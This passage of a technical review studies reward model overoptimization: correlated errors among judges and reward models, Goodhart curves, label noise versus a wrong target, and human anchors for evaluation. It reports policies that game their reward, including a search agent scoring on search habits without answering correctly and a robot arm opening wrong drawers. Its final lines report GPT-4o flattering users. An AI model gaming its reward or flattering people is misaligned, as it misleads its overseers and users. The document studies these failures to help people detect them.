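On the main dataset ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. For the four reward models with Var(c) and Var(u) both at 0.5, half of the error variance is shared, so ρ is 0.5 and the same formula makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models.

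Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, gave 1.99. The RewardBench result matters most here because reward models perform the same task. It also counters the objection that the judges merely shared a reasonable minority reading of ambiguous sentences.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent, so agreement was a poor guarantee of correctness. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the majority was wrong on 36.9 percent of the items where at least one judge dissented.

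Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. The best stable method of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the panel lost compared with independent voting.

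Kohli recommends that developers calculate the effective number of votes for any panel they use. This is good advice, but the calculation requires items with known answers, because the formula uses correlations between the judges' errors, which agreement rates alone don't reveal.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be higher. They also tested reward models on school mathematics problems with exact answers. Choosing from 32 candidates by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the five models achieved individually, on average. The small model that wrote the candidates had produced a correct one for only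 41 percent of the problems. More elaborate ways to combine the scores were not clearly better than the plain average.

### Correcting an error without changing disagreement

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) illustrates the identification limit, although it studies simulated survey respondents rather than reward models. Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 opinion questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58 percent of the error variance.

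Zerhoudi then estimated the shared bias on each question from the human answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. The average error fell by about a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction moved all six models' answers by the same amount, so measuring disagreement alone would not have revealed the improvement.

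Disagreement was more useful for comparing two countries than for judging estimates of a single country. When one estimate was acceptable and the other unacceptable, the unacceptable one showed more disagreement 87 percent of the time for differences between two countries and 71 percent of the time for single countries. This is probably because about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when one country's estimate was subtracted from another's.

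Reward models might benefit in a similar way, since training mostly compares responses to the same prompt, and an error that all models make equally on every response cancels in that comparison. But a shared bias towards lists doesn't cancel when only one of the responses has a list, and a policy can exploit this sort of error. The survey results also give little reason to trust the comparisons that pass a disagreement filter. After setting aside the 20 percent of comparisons with the most disagreement, Zerhoudi still found 54.8 percent of the rest unacceptable, counting only those with a clear verdict, compared with 63.7 percent without the filter.

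### How to read high and low disagreement

High disagreement on optimized responses is good evidence of noise if the models share a design and differ only in their seeds or labels. After prompt offsets are removed, multiplying the disagreement by J/(J − 1) estimates the noise variance. More labels of the same kind, or a larger ensemble, should reduce this part of the error. The estimate doesn't limit how large the models' shared error could be, so it can't establish that noise is the main cause. If the models have different designs, the disagreement may not be noise. For example, the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models of Christian and colleagues disagreed because of their base models, even when trained on identical preference data.

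Low disagreement supports only the conclusion that whatever differed between the models did not cause large errors. Perfectly accurate models would also disagree little, so low disagreement is evidence of a shared cause only when something else, such as a human check, shows that the proxy and the intended reward have diverged. In the example of the two medicines, a pharmacist might estimate the total error at 2.5 points, and a comparison with a held-out reward model might put the noise at 0.8. Both estimates are needed to infer the remaining 1.7 points of shared error. Attributing those 1.7 points to misspecification would also require the two reward models to have separate labels and separate pretraining.

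A stronger version of the test would give each reward model its own pretraining seed and its own labels from the same pool of people. It would keep at least one model out of the optimization, as Bai and colleagues did, because the difference between the optimized and held-out models' scores measures the noise that the policy exploited. An overall measure of spread also includes noise that the policy never exploited. Repeating the test with several times as many labels would be a further check, because a gap caused by label noise should shrink.

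Even this version would miss target error, because all the labels would come from the same people working under the same instructions. Collecting labels from different groups would expose some of it. If one reward model were trained on labels from crowdworkers with a minute per comparison and another on labels from pharmacists with time to look things up, a lasting disagreement between the models would suggest that the two groups reward different things. The models' scores still could not show which group was closer to what the designers wanted.

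## What overoptimization curves can and cannot show

Comparing reward models' scores can't expose an error they all share, so researchers also score the policy with a measure closer to the intended reward. They optimize the policy increasingly hard against one proxy and plot both rewards against the optimization pressure. The proxy reward keeps climbing, while the intended reward often rises, levels off and then falls. Quite different errors can produce the same curve, so a gentle levelling-off is usually not enough to diagnose noise, or a steep fall to diagnose a wrong target. Changing one part of the set-up and redrawing the curve is much more informative.

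### Two formulas for the hump

The best-known curves come from Gao and colleagues. The horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence from n, so n = 1,000 corresponds to a d of about 2.4. The vertical axis is the average score from the gold reward model, with the starting policy set to zero and the gold scores scaled to a variance of 1.

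They took the square root because it makes the curves simpler. If scores follow a normal distribution, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is a straight line when plotted against d. The proxy scores did grow roughly in a straight line. The gold scores bent downwards, and two formulas fitted them well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

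reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and it returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance, and it returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite there.

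With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so a best-of-n curve may show only the beginning of the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. But the formulas describe averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer got a higher gold score than the correct answer, so gold scores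 can be wrong even though the experiment uses them as the standard.

### What can cause the fall when the labels are perfect

The gold model is the intended reward by construction, so target error can't cause the downturn in these experiments. Random label errors can't cause it either, because Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They had also tried drawing labels at random, but got noisier results. Their labels record which response is better and not by how much, but best-of-n uses only the order, which the labels have right.

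Human labellers typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so Coste and colleagues considered noise-free labels unrealistic and flipped some of them.

Even with perfect labels, each proxy can have sampling error because it was trained on a finite set of pairs, usually 90,000. So the downturn must come from sampling error, model-class error or both.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model separately. With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger reward models had the same effects. They also checked that the benefit of more data came from the additional labels rather than from longer training. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting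 50% every time. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684 and no change in the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* hypothesizes that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and reports weak evidence for this. If so, a small model trained on many labels and a large model trained on few could produce the same curve, even though more labels would help the large model much more.

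The coefficients don't separate noise from misspecification either. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. But they expect causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so a systematic bias toward long answers would affect α in the same way as random noise.

### Humps from noisy labels and from noiseless proxies

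In other experiments, performance rose and then fell only when the labels were noisy. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter language model with labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they flipped 25 percent of the time. They measured how often each policy's answers beat a reference model's. This win rate rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy pool. It didn't fall with the single GPT-4 prompt, although that prompt agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another human did (65 percent for the prompt, 66 percent for the human).

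Removing the flips from the pool and adding flips to the GPT-4 labels showed that the flips caused most of the effect. Best-of-n kept improving with unflipped labels from either source. The lowest tested flip rate that produced a downturn was 25 percent, and a rate of 17.5 percent did not produce one.

These results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who saw downturns without any flips, but the difference is probably due to the range of the experiments. Gao and colleagues used reward models as small as 3 million parameters and went up to n = 60,000, while Dubois and colleagues used a much larger model and normally stopped at n = 1,024. A curve that shows no downturn may have ended before reaching one.

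In all three conditions, the same kind of annotator supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, so these curves can't show target error either, even when the annotators are people. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62 percent of the time and an answer with a list 69 percent of the time. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length of answers, from 278 to 570 characters. If the designers had wanted short answers, part of the rise in the curve would have come from answers that were worse for their purpose.

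A curve with no downturn can be misleading. The curve in the GPT-4 condition had none, but when people judged a policy trained on GPT-4's labels, it won 50 percent of comparisons, while a policy trained on human labels won 55 percent.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports a downturn under human evaluation. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy had improved by step 79 but had become much worse by step 158, although the proxy reward rose throughout. In a separate experiment with a gold model, adding 15 percent label noise lowered the gold scores of every training method tested. Label noise can therefore do harm, but the downturn under human evaluation could have had other causes.

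A good fit to one of Gao and colleagues' formulas doesn't help identify the cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Summaries from these policies, as judged by GPT-4, also got better and then worse as KL divergence grew, and the decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the downturn.

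Target error alone can also produce a hump. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions, and explains it geometrically. Here is a simple example with invented numbers and no noise. Suppose a policy can divide one unit of effort between accuracy x and polish y. The designers value 2x + y, but the proxy is x + 2y. Starting from zero effort, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two parts polish for each part accuracy, which raises both rewards. When the effort runs out, at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, the intended reward is 1.33 and the proxy is 1.67. After that, the policy can raise the proxy only by giving up accuracy for polish. Once all the effort goes to polish, the proxy has risen to 2 and the intended reward has fallen to 1.

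### Why the tails of the error matter

The earlier calculation for normally distributed noise showed a growing gap between the proxy and the true value, but no downturn in the true value. Whether independent error can cause a downturn depends on how often it takes extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same split of the proxy into a true value V and an error X. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, for example if it falls like 1/x³. Other errors, including normal ones, are light-tailed.

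"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty far enough makes the true value arbitrarily high. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and achieving no more true value than it does.

An example shows how the second result is possible even though a small KL divergence is supposed to limit what a policy can gain. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 to its average score with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives responses scoring above 100,000, but only once in 10,000 times, it still adds at least 10, and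 the divergence falls to about 0.002. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 50. The theorem guarantees that such low-divergence policies exist, but not that training will find one.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold when the error is independent and heavy-tailed brings the average true value back to that of the starting policy, so independent noise can produce a hump. This happens because a high enough score almost always comes from a huge error unrelated to quality.

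If a reward model's error is independent of quality, selecting high-scoring responses can't lower average quality below its starting level, because a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any score threshold. The same holds for best-of-n and for the ideal solution with a KL penalty. By this argument, a fall below the starting level means that the error depends on quality, or that something other than the reward went wrong in training. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, judges rated the trained policies worse than the base model when they set the rubric aside.

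Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their scores have light or heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a chat model, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, although a stronger search might find evidence of heavier ones.

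If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimization should not occur, but Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The error can depend on quality without being systematically biased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. Among responses that score above 1, the average quality is about 0.74. Among those that score above 3, it is only about 0.34, because nearly all are mediocre responses with large positive errors. A reward model could have this problem because it saw too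 few mediocre responses, in which case more labels would fix it.

### A rising curve can hide a wrong target

A curve with no downturn doesn't prove that the target is good. Suppose a response's accuracy q and length l are independent and standard normal, and the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences perfectly. The labellers like both accuracy and length, so the proxy reward is q + l. The designers want accuracy and mildly dislike length, so the intended reward is q − 0.5l.

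The best of 100 responses has an average proxy score of 3.55. Each point of proxy score brings a quarter of a point of intended reward, so the intended reward is about 0.89. It keeps rising with n, so nothing in the curve looks wrong. But choosing by the intended reward would have gained 2.80, so using the wrong target loses more than two-thirds of the available improvement.

Pure noise can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose the intended reward has a variance of 0.5 and the proxy adds independent normal noise with a variance of 1.5. The proxy score again has a variance of 2, each extra point of it again comes with an average of a quarter point of intended reward, and the best of 100 again gains 0.89. The two curves are identical for every n. Unlimited labels would double the gain to 1.77 in this second case but would not change it in the first.

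### How far a given number of comparisons goes

Since the two cases differ in what more labels would do, it helps to know how much improvement to expect from more labels when nothing else is wrong. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one:

achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

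One half of the formula comes from the KL budget, which allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, as before. The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives the log M. (The full version multiplies M by the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.) Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the limit, by comparing every pair in a smaller set of about √(2M) responses.

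So a developer with more labels can optimize only slightly harder. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, a 40 percent increase for 500 times the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. They fitted four formulas to these peak scores. The table gives the share of variance that each formula explained for best-of-n.

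| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

They generated the noisy labels by sampling each preference from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The law still fitted, though a little less closely. √log M explained 94.7 to 99.2 percent of the variance across all ten settings. These include the 4-billion-parameter proxy, which they tested only without noise.

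The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker because √log M and log M have nearly the same shape over this range. With the smallest proxy, the two fits were statistically indistinguishable.

The experiment also violated some of the theory's assumptions, since the gold scores for individual prompts were visibly skewed, but the law still held. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, without training any policy. They also used a gold model instead of human labels, which again excluded target error.

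### Redrawing the curve with more labels

These results suggest a test, although neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues propose it as a diagnosis. The test is to retrain the reward model on more labels of the same kind, optimize against it in the same way, and see whether the peak moves. The peak should move outwards and upwards if sampling error causes the downturn, but should settle at a position that further labels don't change if misspecification causes it.

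Developers can do this without buying new labels by training reward models on 1 percent, 10 percent and all of an existing dataset, with the same base model, training recipe and starting policy. They should train several reward models at each size, because individual ones vary, and make the smallest set large enough for the models to learn from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

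The increases in the number of labels have to be large. If the best KL budget grows in proportion to the logarithms in Aouad and colleagues' two bounds, four times as many labels would raise it by only 0.7 to 1.4. For best-of-n, the best n would increase by a factor of two to four. If the budget started at 5, the peak would rise by only 7 to 13 percent, which a modest evaluation could easily miss. A hundred times as many labels would raise the peak by 21 to 39 percent.

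What an overoptimization curve can show also depends on who scores the policy. Labels of the same kind used to train the reward model can't reveal target error, so the test needs a second curve, scored by an anchor.

| Peak under the same labellers | Peak under the anchor | Likely cause of the remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | Sampling error, at least in part |
| Moves | Stays | Target error |
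| Stays | Stays | Model-class error, or too small an increase in labels |

In the last case, training a larger reward model on the same labels would help distinguish the two explanations. In the first case, a moving peak doesn't prove that random variation in the labels was the cause, because Christian and colleagues found that part of a base model's influence also fades with more data.

Improvement under the anchor also doesn't mean that the target is right. With standard normal noise added to the accuracy-and-length proxy, the best of 100 has an intended reward of 0.72. Removing all the noise with more labels raises this to 0.89, which is still far below 2.80. The test can show that sampling error matters without showing that it is the main problem.

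If the target is bad enough, more labels make the results worse. Suppose the designers dislike length so much that the intended reward is q − 2l. The best of 100 scores −1.45 with the noise and −1.77 without it, because without noise the reward model learns the wrong preference more precisely. Poor generalization can also cause a decline like this, so a decline alone doesn't establish target error. In the experiments with noisy preferences in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), more data of the same kind also appeared to make the results worse. The reward learned from mislabelled data was closer to the true reward on the situations in the training data, but further from it on the situations that the policy reached.

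### When the length limit is the suspect

A score and a quality measure can diverge for reasons other than noise or a wrong preference. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent accuracy, almost entirely because most of its responses never gave an answer. About 35 of the 320 responses did, and 65.7 percent of those were right, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but so few answers are weak evidence that the model had kept its ability. The responses had also grown until they reached the 256-token limit. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have reached the limit before giving one. Testing the same model with a higher limit would have distinguished these explanations, but the study left that test for future work.

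Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had a similar suspicion about a search agent and did change the response-length limit. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of five terms, which covered how well the final answer matched the correct one, the use of retrieved text, the number of searches, repeated searches and invalid actions. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact matches on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The run collapsed around step 1,302, with responses so long that the limit cut them off.

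To test whether truncation was the cause, Verma doubled the maximum length. The run collapsed again at step 1,416, which ruled out the old limit as the root cause. Verma then blamed the summed reward, which let the agent earn points for good search habits without answering correctly. Verma changed the reward so that those points counted only to the extent that the answer was right, and reports that this stopped the reward hacking. The diagnosis is plausible, but the length test ruled out only one alternative, and in a later run without the correctness condition the agent got worse without collapsing.

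## What fresh human judgements can settle

An overoptimization curve or disagreement between reward models can expose a wrong target only if someone outside the training process also scores the responses. The most direct way to get these scores is to ask people to judge what the optimized policy writes. What developers can learn from the judgements depends mostly on who the judges are and how much time and information they have. Judges also make mistakes that the policy may have learned to exploit.

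### Judging what the policy does after training

Developers usually check a reward model on responses that existed before optimization. Afrin and Shihab warn that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't replace evaluating the optimized policy's responses.

The usual check can miss a lot, as a robotics experiment shows. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. Before training, Robometer looked accurate, scoring the success above the failure in 85 percent of pairs. But most of the failures were easy to recognize because the arm had achieved very little. When the arm had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

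Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent. It also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24 percent of trials, up from 8 percent before training. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well, so an outside evaluation should also record the types of failure.

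### Which judges test which error

In the example of the two medicines, two groups of judges could check whether people prefer the long response over the reference answer, as the proxy predicts.

| Source | Preference for the long response | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's prediction | 95% | |
| New labels from the same pool, with the same instructions | 88% | Noise and model-class error |
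| Pharmacists who look the interaction up | 62% | Target error |

New labels from the same pool test only how well the reward model fits the labels. Researchers can test the labels themselves against the pharmacists' judgements or, where one exists, an outcome measure, such as whether the right drawer is open or a program passes a thorough set of tests.

If the two groups' judgements differ, the developer still has to find out why. The pharmacists have more knowledge, unlimited time and new instructions, and any of these could explain the gap. Giving the original labellers ten minutes, or the pharmacists one minute, would show how much of the gap comes from haste and how much from missing knowledge.

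### How many judgements it takes

Suppose that people really prefer the optimized policy's responses 55 percent of the time, and we want an 80 percent chance of telling this from 50 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula gives

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small preference takes a very large number of judgements.

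| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

A 55 percent preference is a lead of only 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The target error in the medicines example is far larger, and about 40 judgements from each group would be enough to distinguish 88 percent from 62 percent. So a small panel of experts can reveal a badly wrong target, but can't rule out a slightly wrong one.

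Comparing two groups takes more judgements than comparing one group with a fixed 50 percent. If labellers prefer the new policy 55 percent of the time and experts 50 percent, separate samples would need about 1,560 comparisons each to detect the difference. Having both groups judge the same pairs takes fewer judgements. If they disagree on 30 percent of pairs, about 940 pairs are enough.

These figures assume independent comparisons, which usually means a different prompt each time. Five people judging each of 156 pairs also gives 780 judgements, but their verdicts on the same pair will be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges makes the 780 judgements equivalent to about 355 independent ones.

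### Slips and lasting differences between people

Using several judges per pair helps to explain why labels conflict. Suppose 74 percent of labels favour answer A over answer B. In one group, everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 26 percent of the time. In another, 80 percent of people prefer A, 20 percent prefer B, and each person mistakenly picks the answer they don't prefer 10 percent of the time. Both groups favour A in 74 percent of labels, and in both, two people agree 62 percent of the time, so nobody could tell the groups apart with one label per person.

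Asking the same people again, after long enough for them to forget their first choice, distinguishes the two groups. People in the first group agree with their own earlier choice only 62 percent of the time, no more often than they agree with a stranger. People in the second group agree with their own earlier choice 82 percent of the time. The gap between 82 and 62 percent indicates lasting differences between people.

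Collecting more labels will average out random mistakes, but it won't resolve persistent disagreements between labellers or show whether they reflect different values or a misunderstanding. A labeller who is always swayed by an answer's length is just as consistent as one who has good reasons to want detail. If every labeller has the same weakness, their labels will be wrong even though they agree closely with their own earlier judgements and with each other.

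Statistical models of labelling often blur this distinction. Liu and colleagues describe a common one that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number β for each person. With a score difference of 2, someone with β = 1 picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for someone with β = 0.5. But a single β can't represent a person who is reliable about recipes and unreliable about medicines. A person whose preferences differ from the majority's on some topics may also get a low β and look careless. Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate, such as the preferences of the average person, a subgroup, or each user.

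### Pooling people with different aims

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeller's income, the date, and which of two sets of instructions the labeller followed.

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to unlimited labels still rank responses by their average usefulness if hidden context only adds independent random variation, with the same distribution for every response, to how useful each one seems. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some responses more than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

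Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases no method based only on comparisons can always recover the ranking by average usefulness, even with unlimited data. In the same example, mentioning the grant raised average usefulness only because the minority who benefited gained ten units each. If they gained one unit each, mentioning it would lower average usefulness by 0.6 units. Exactly 80 percent of labels favour leaving the grant out in both cases, so collecting more labels cannot reveal which case is real.

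Asking people to rate how useful each answer is, instead of comparing answers, can recover the average usefulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a regression on these ratings converges to that average. This relies on people using the rating scale in a similar way, which comparisons don't require.

They also offer a way to detect hidden context in existing labels. Their reward model predicts a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the response itself explains. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where one set of labels records which reply is more helpful and another records which is more harmless. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so r² depends heavily on the version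 used, but combining the labels lowered it both times. Ordinary labelling mistakes also lower r², so a low value doesn't prove that people want different things, but it is a reason to collect repeated labels.

Pooling the two aims made the reward model more likely to prefer harmful replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers and compared the scores of a harmful and a safe reply to each. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 3.7 percent of the prompts when trained on the harmlessness labels alone, and for 25.1 percent when trained on the combined labels.

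### When the anchor is wrong too

Experts slip as well, and their slips distort the diagnosis in a particular direction. As before, reward model j scores a response at its true quality q plus an error e. A pharmacist rates it at q + η, where η is the pharmacist's error. Subtracting the pharmacist's rating from the score gives

estimated error of model j = (q + e) − (q + η) = e − η

The estimated error of every reward model contains the same −η, so it looks like an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if η is independent of the models' errors, it adds its full variance to the apparent error of the models' average score. η doesn't change how much the models disagree, because it cancels like any other shared error.

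One simulation used four models whose average score had a true error variance of 0.625, as in the earlier example where half of each model's error variance was shared. With an anchor whose own errors had a variance of 1, the estimated error variance of that average rose to 1.626. Someone who took the anchor as the truth would put the shared error variance at about 1.5 instead of 0.5, and might blame the labels for the pharmacist's inconsistency.

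A second anchor fixes this, provided its errors are independent of the first anchor's and of the models'. Write ē for the error of the models' average score, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the two anchors. Multiply the two estimated errors for each response, then average over responses:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = average of ē² = variance of ē

The other products, ē × η₁, ē × η₂ and η₁ × η₂, average to zero when the errors are independent and have mean zero. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 however noisy the anchors were.

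Real anchors are rarely so independent. Any error that the two anchors share with each other but not with the reward models stays in the estimate and inflates it. An error that both share with the reward models lowers it. If two pharmacists and all the reward models overrate a confident tone to the same degree, the subtraction removes that bias and the estimate comes out too low. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

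Two plausible standards can rank the same responses very differently. In one study, two reward models from different families served as learned anchors, and each ranked eight responses to every prompt. On school mathematics problems, their rank correlation was 0.42, and when at least one response was correct, each model ranked a correct one first about 70 percent of the time. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so responses that one model ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on those prompts, but nobody can tell which without an exact check.

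Precise estimates also require many response pairs. Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance, using 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems. The margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically about 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

### A judge can agree overall and still choose badly

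Because good judgements are expensive, developers often use them only to check a cheaper judge, then rely on that judge for everything else. The check is usually a single correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why that correlation can mislead.

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. This method picked the best response 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

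Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this, but best-of-n chooses only between answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up only 26 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 19 percent of that in the reference scores. These figures imply that the ability to distinguish between answers to the same prompt contributes only 0.06 of the original correlation of 0.47.

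Easy cases can inflate the correlation further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart.

Part of the weakness came from the scoring format. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. When choosing between two responses, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21 to 61 percent. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

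The share captured also varied by judge. Among five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, it ranged from 19 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 69 percent for GPT-5.2, and every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are themselves proxies, so a judge that shares their errors would look better than it is. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model is fit for optimization should therefore collect trusted judgements on several similar responses to each prompt.

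### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's checks failed to stop the release.

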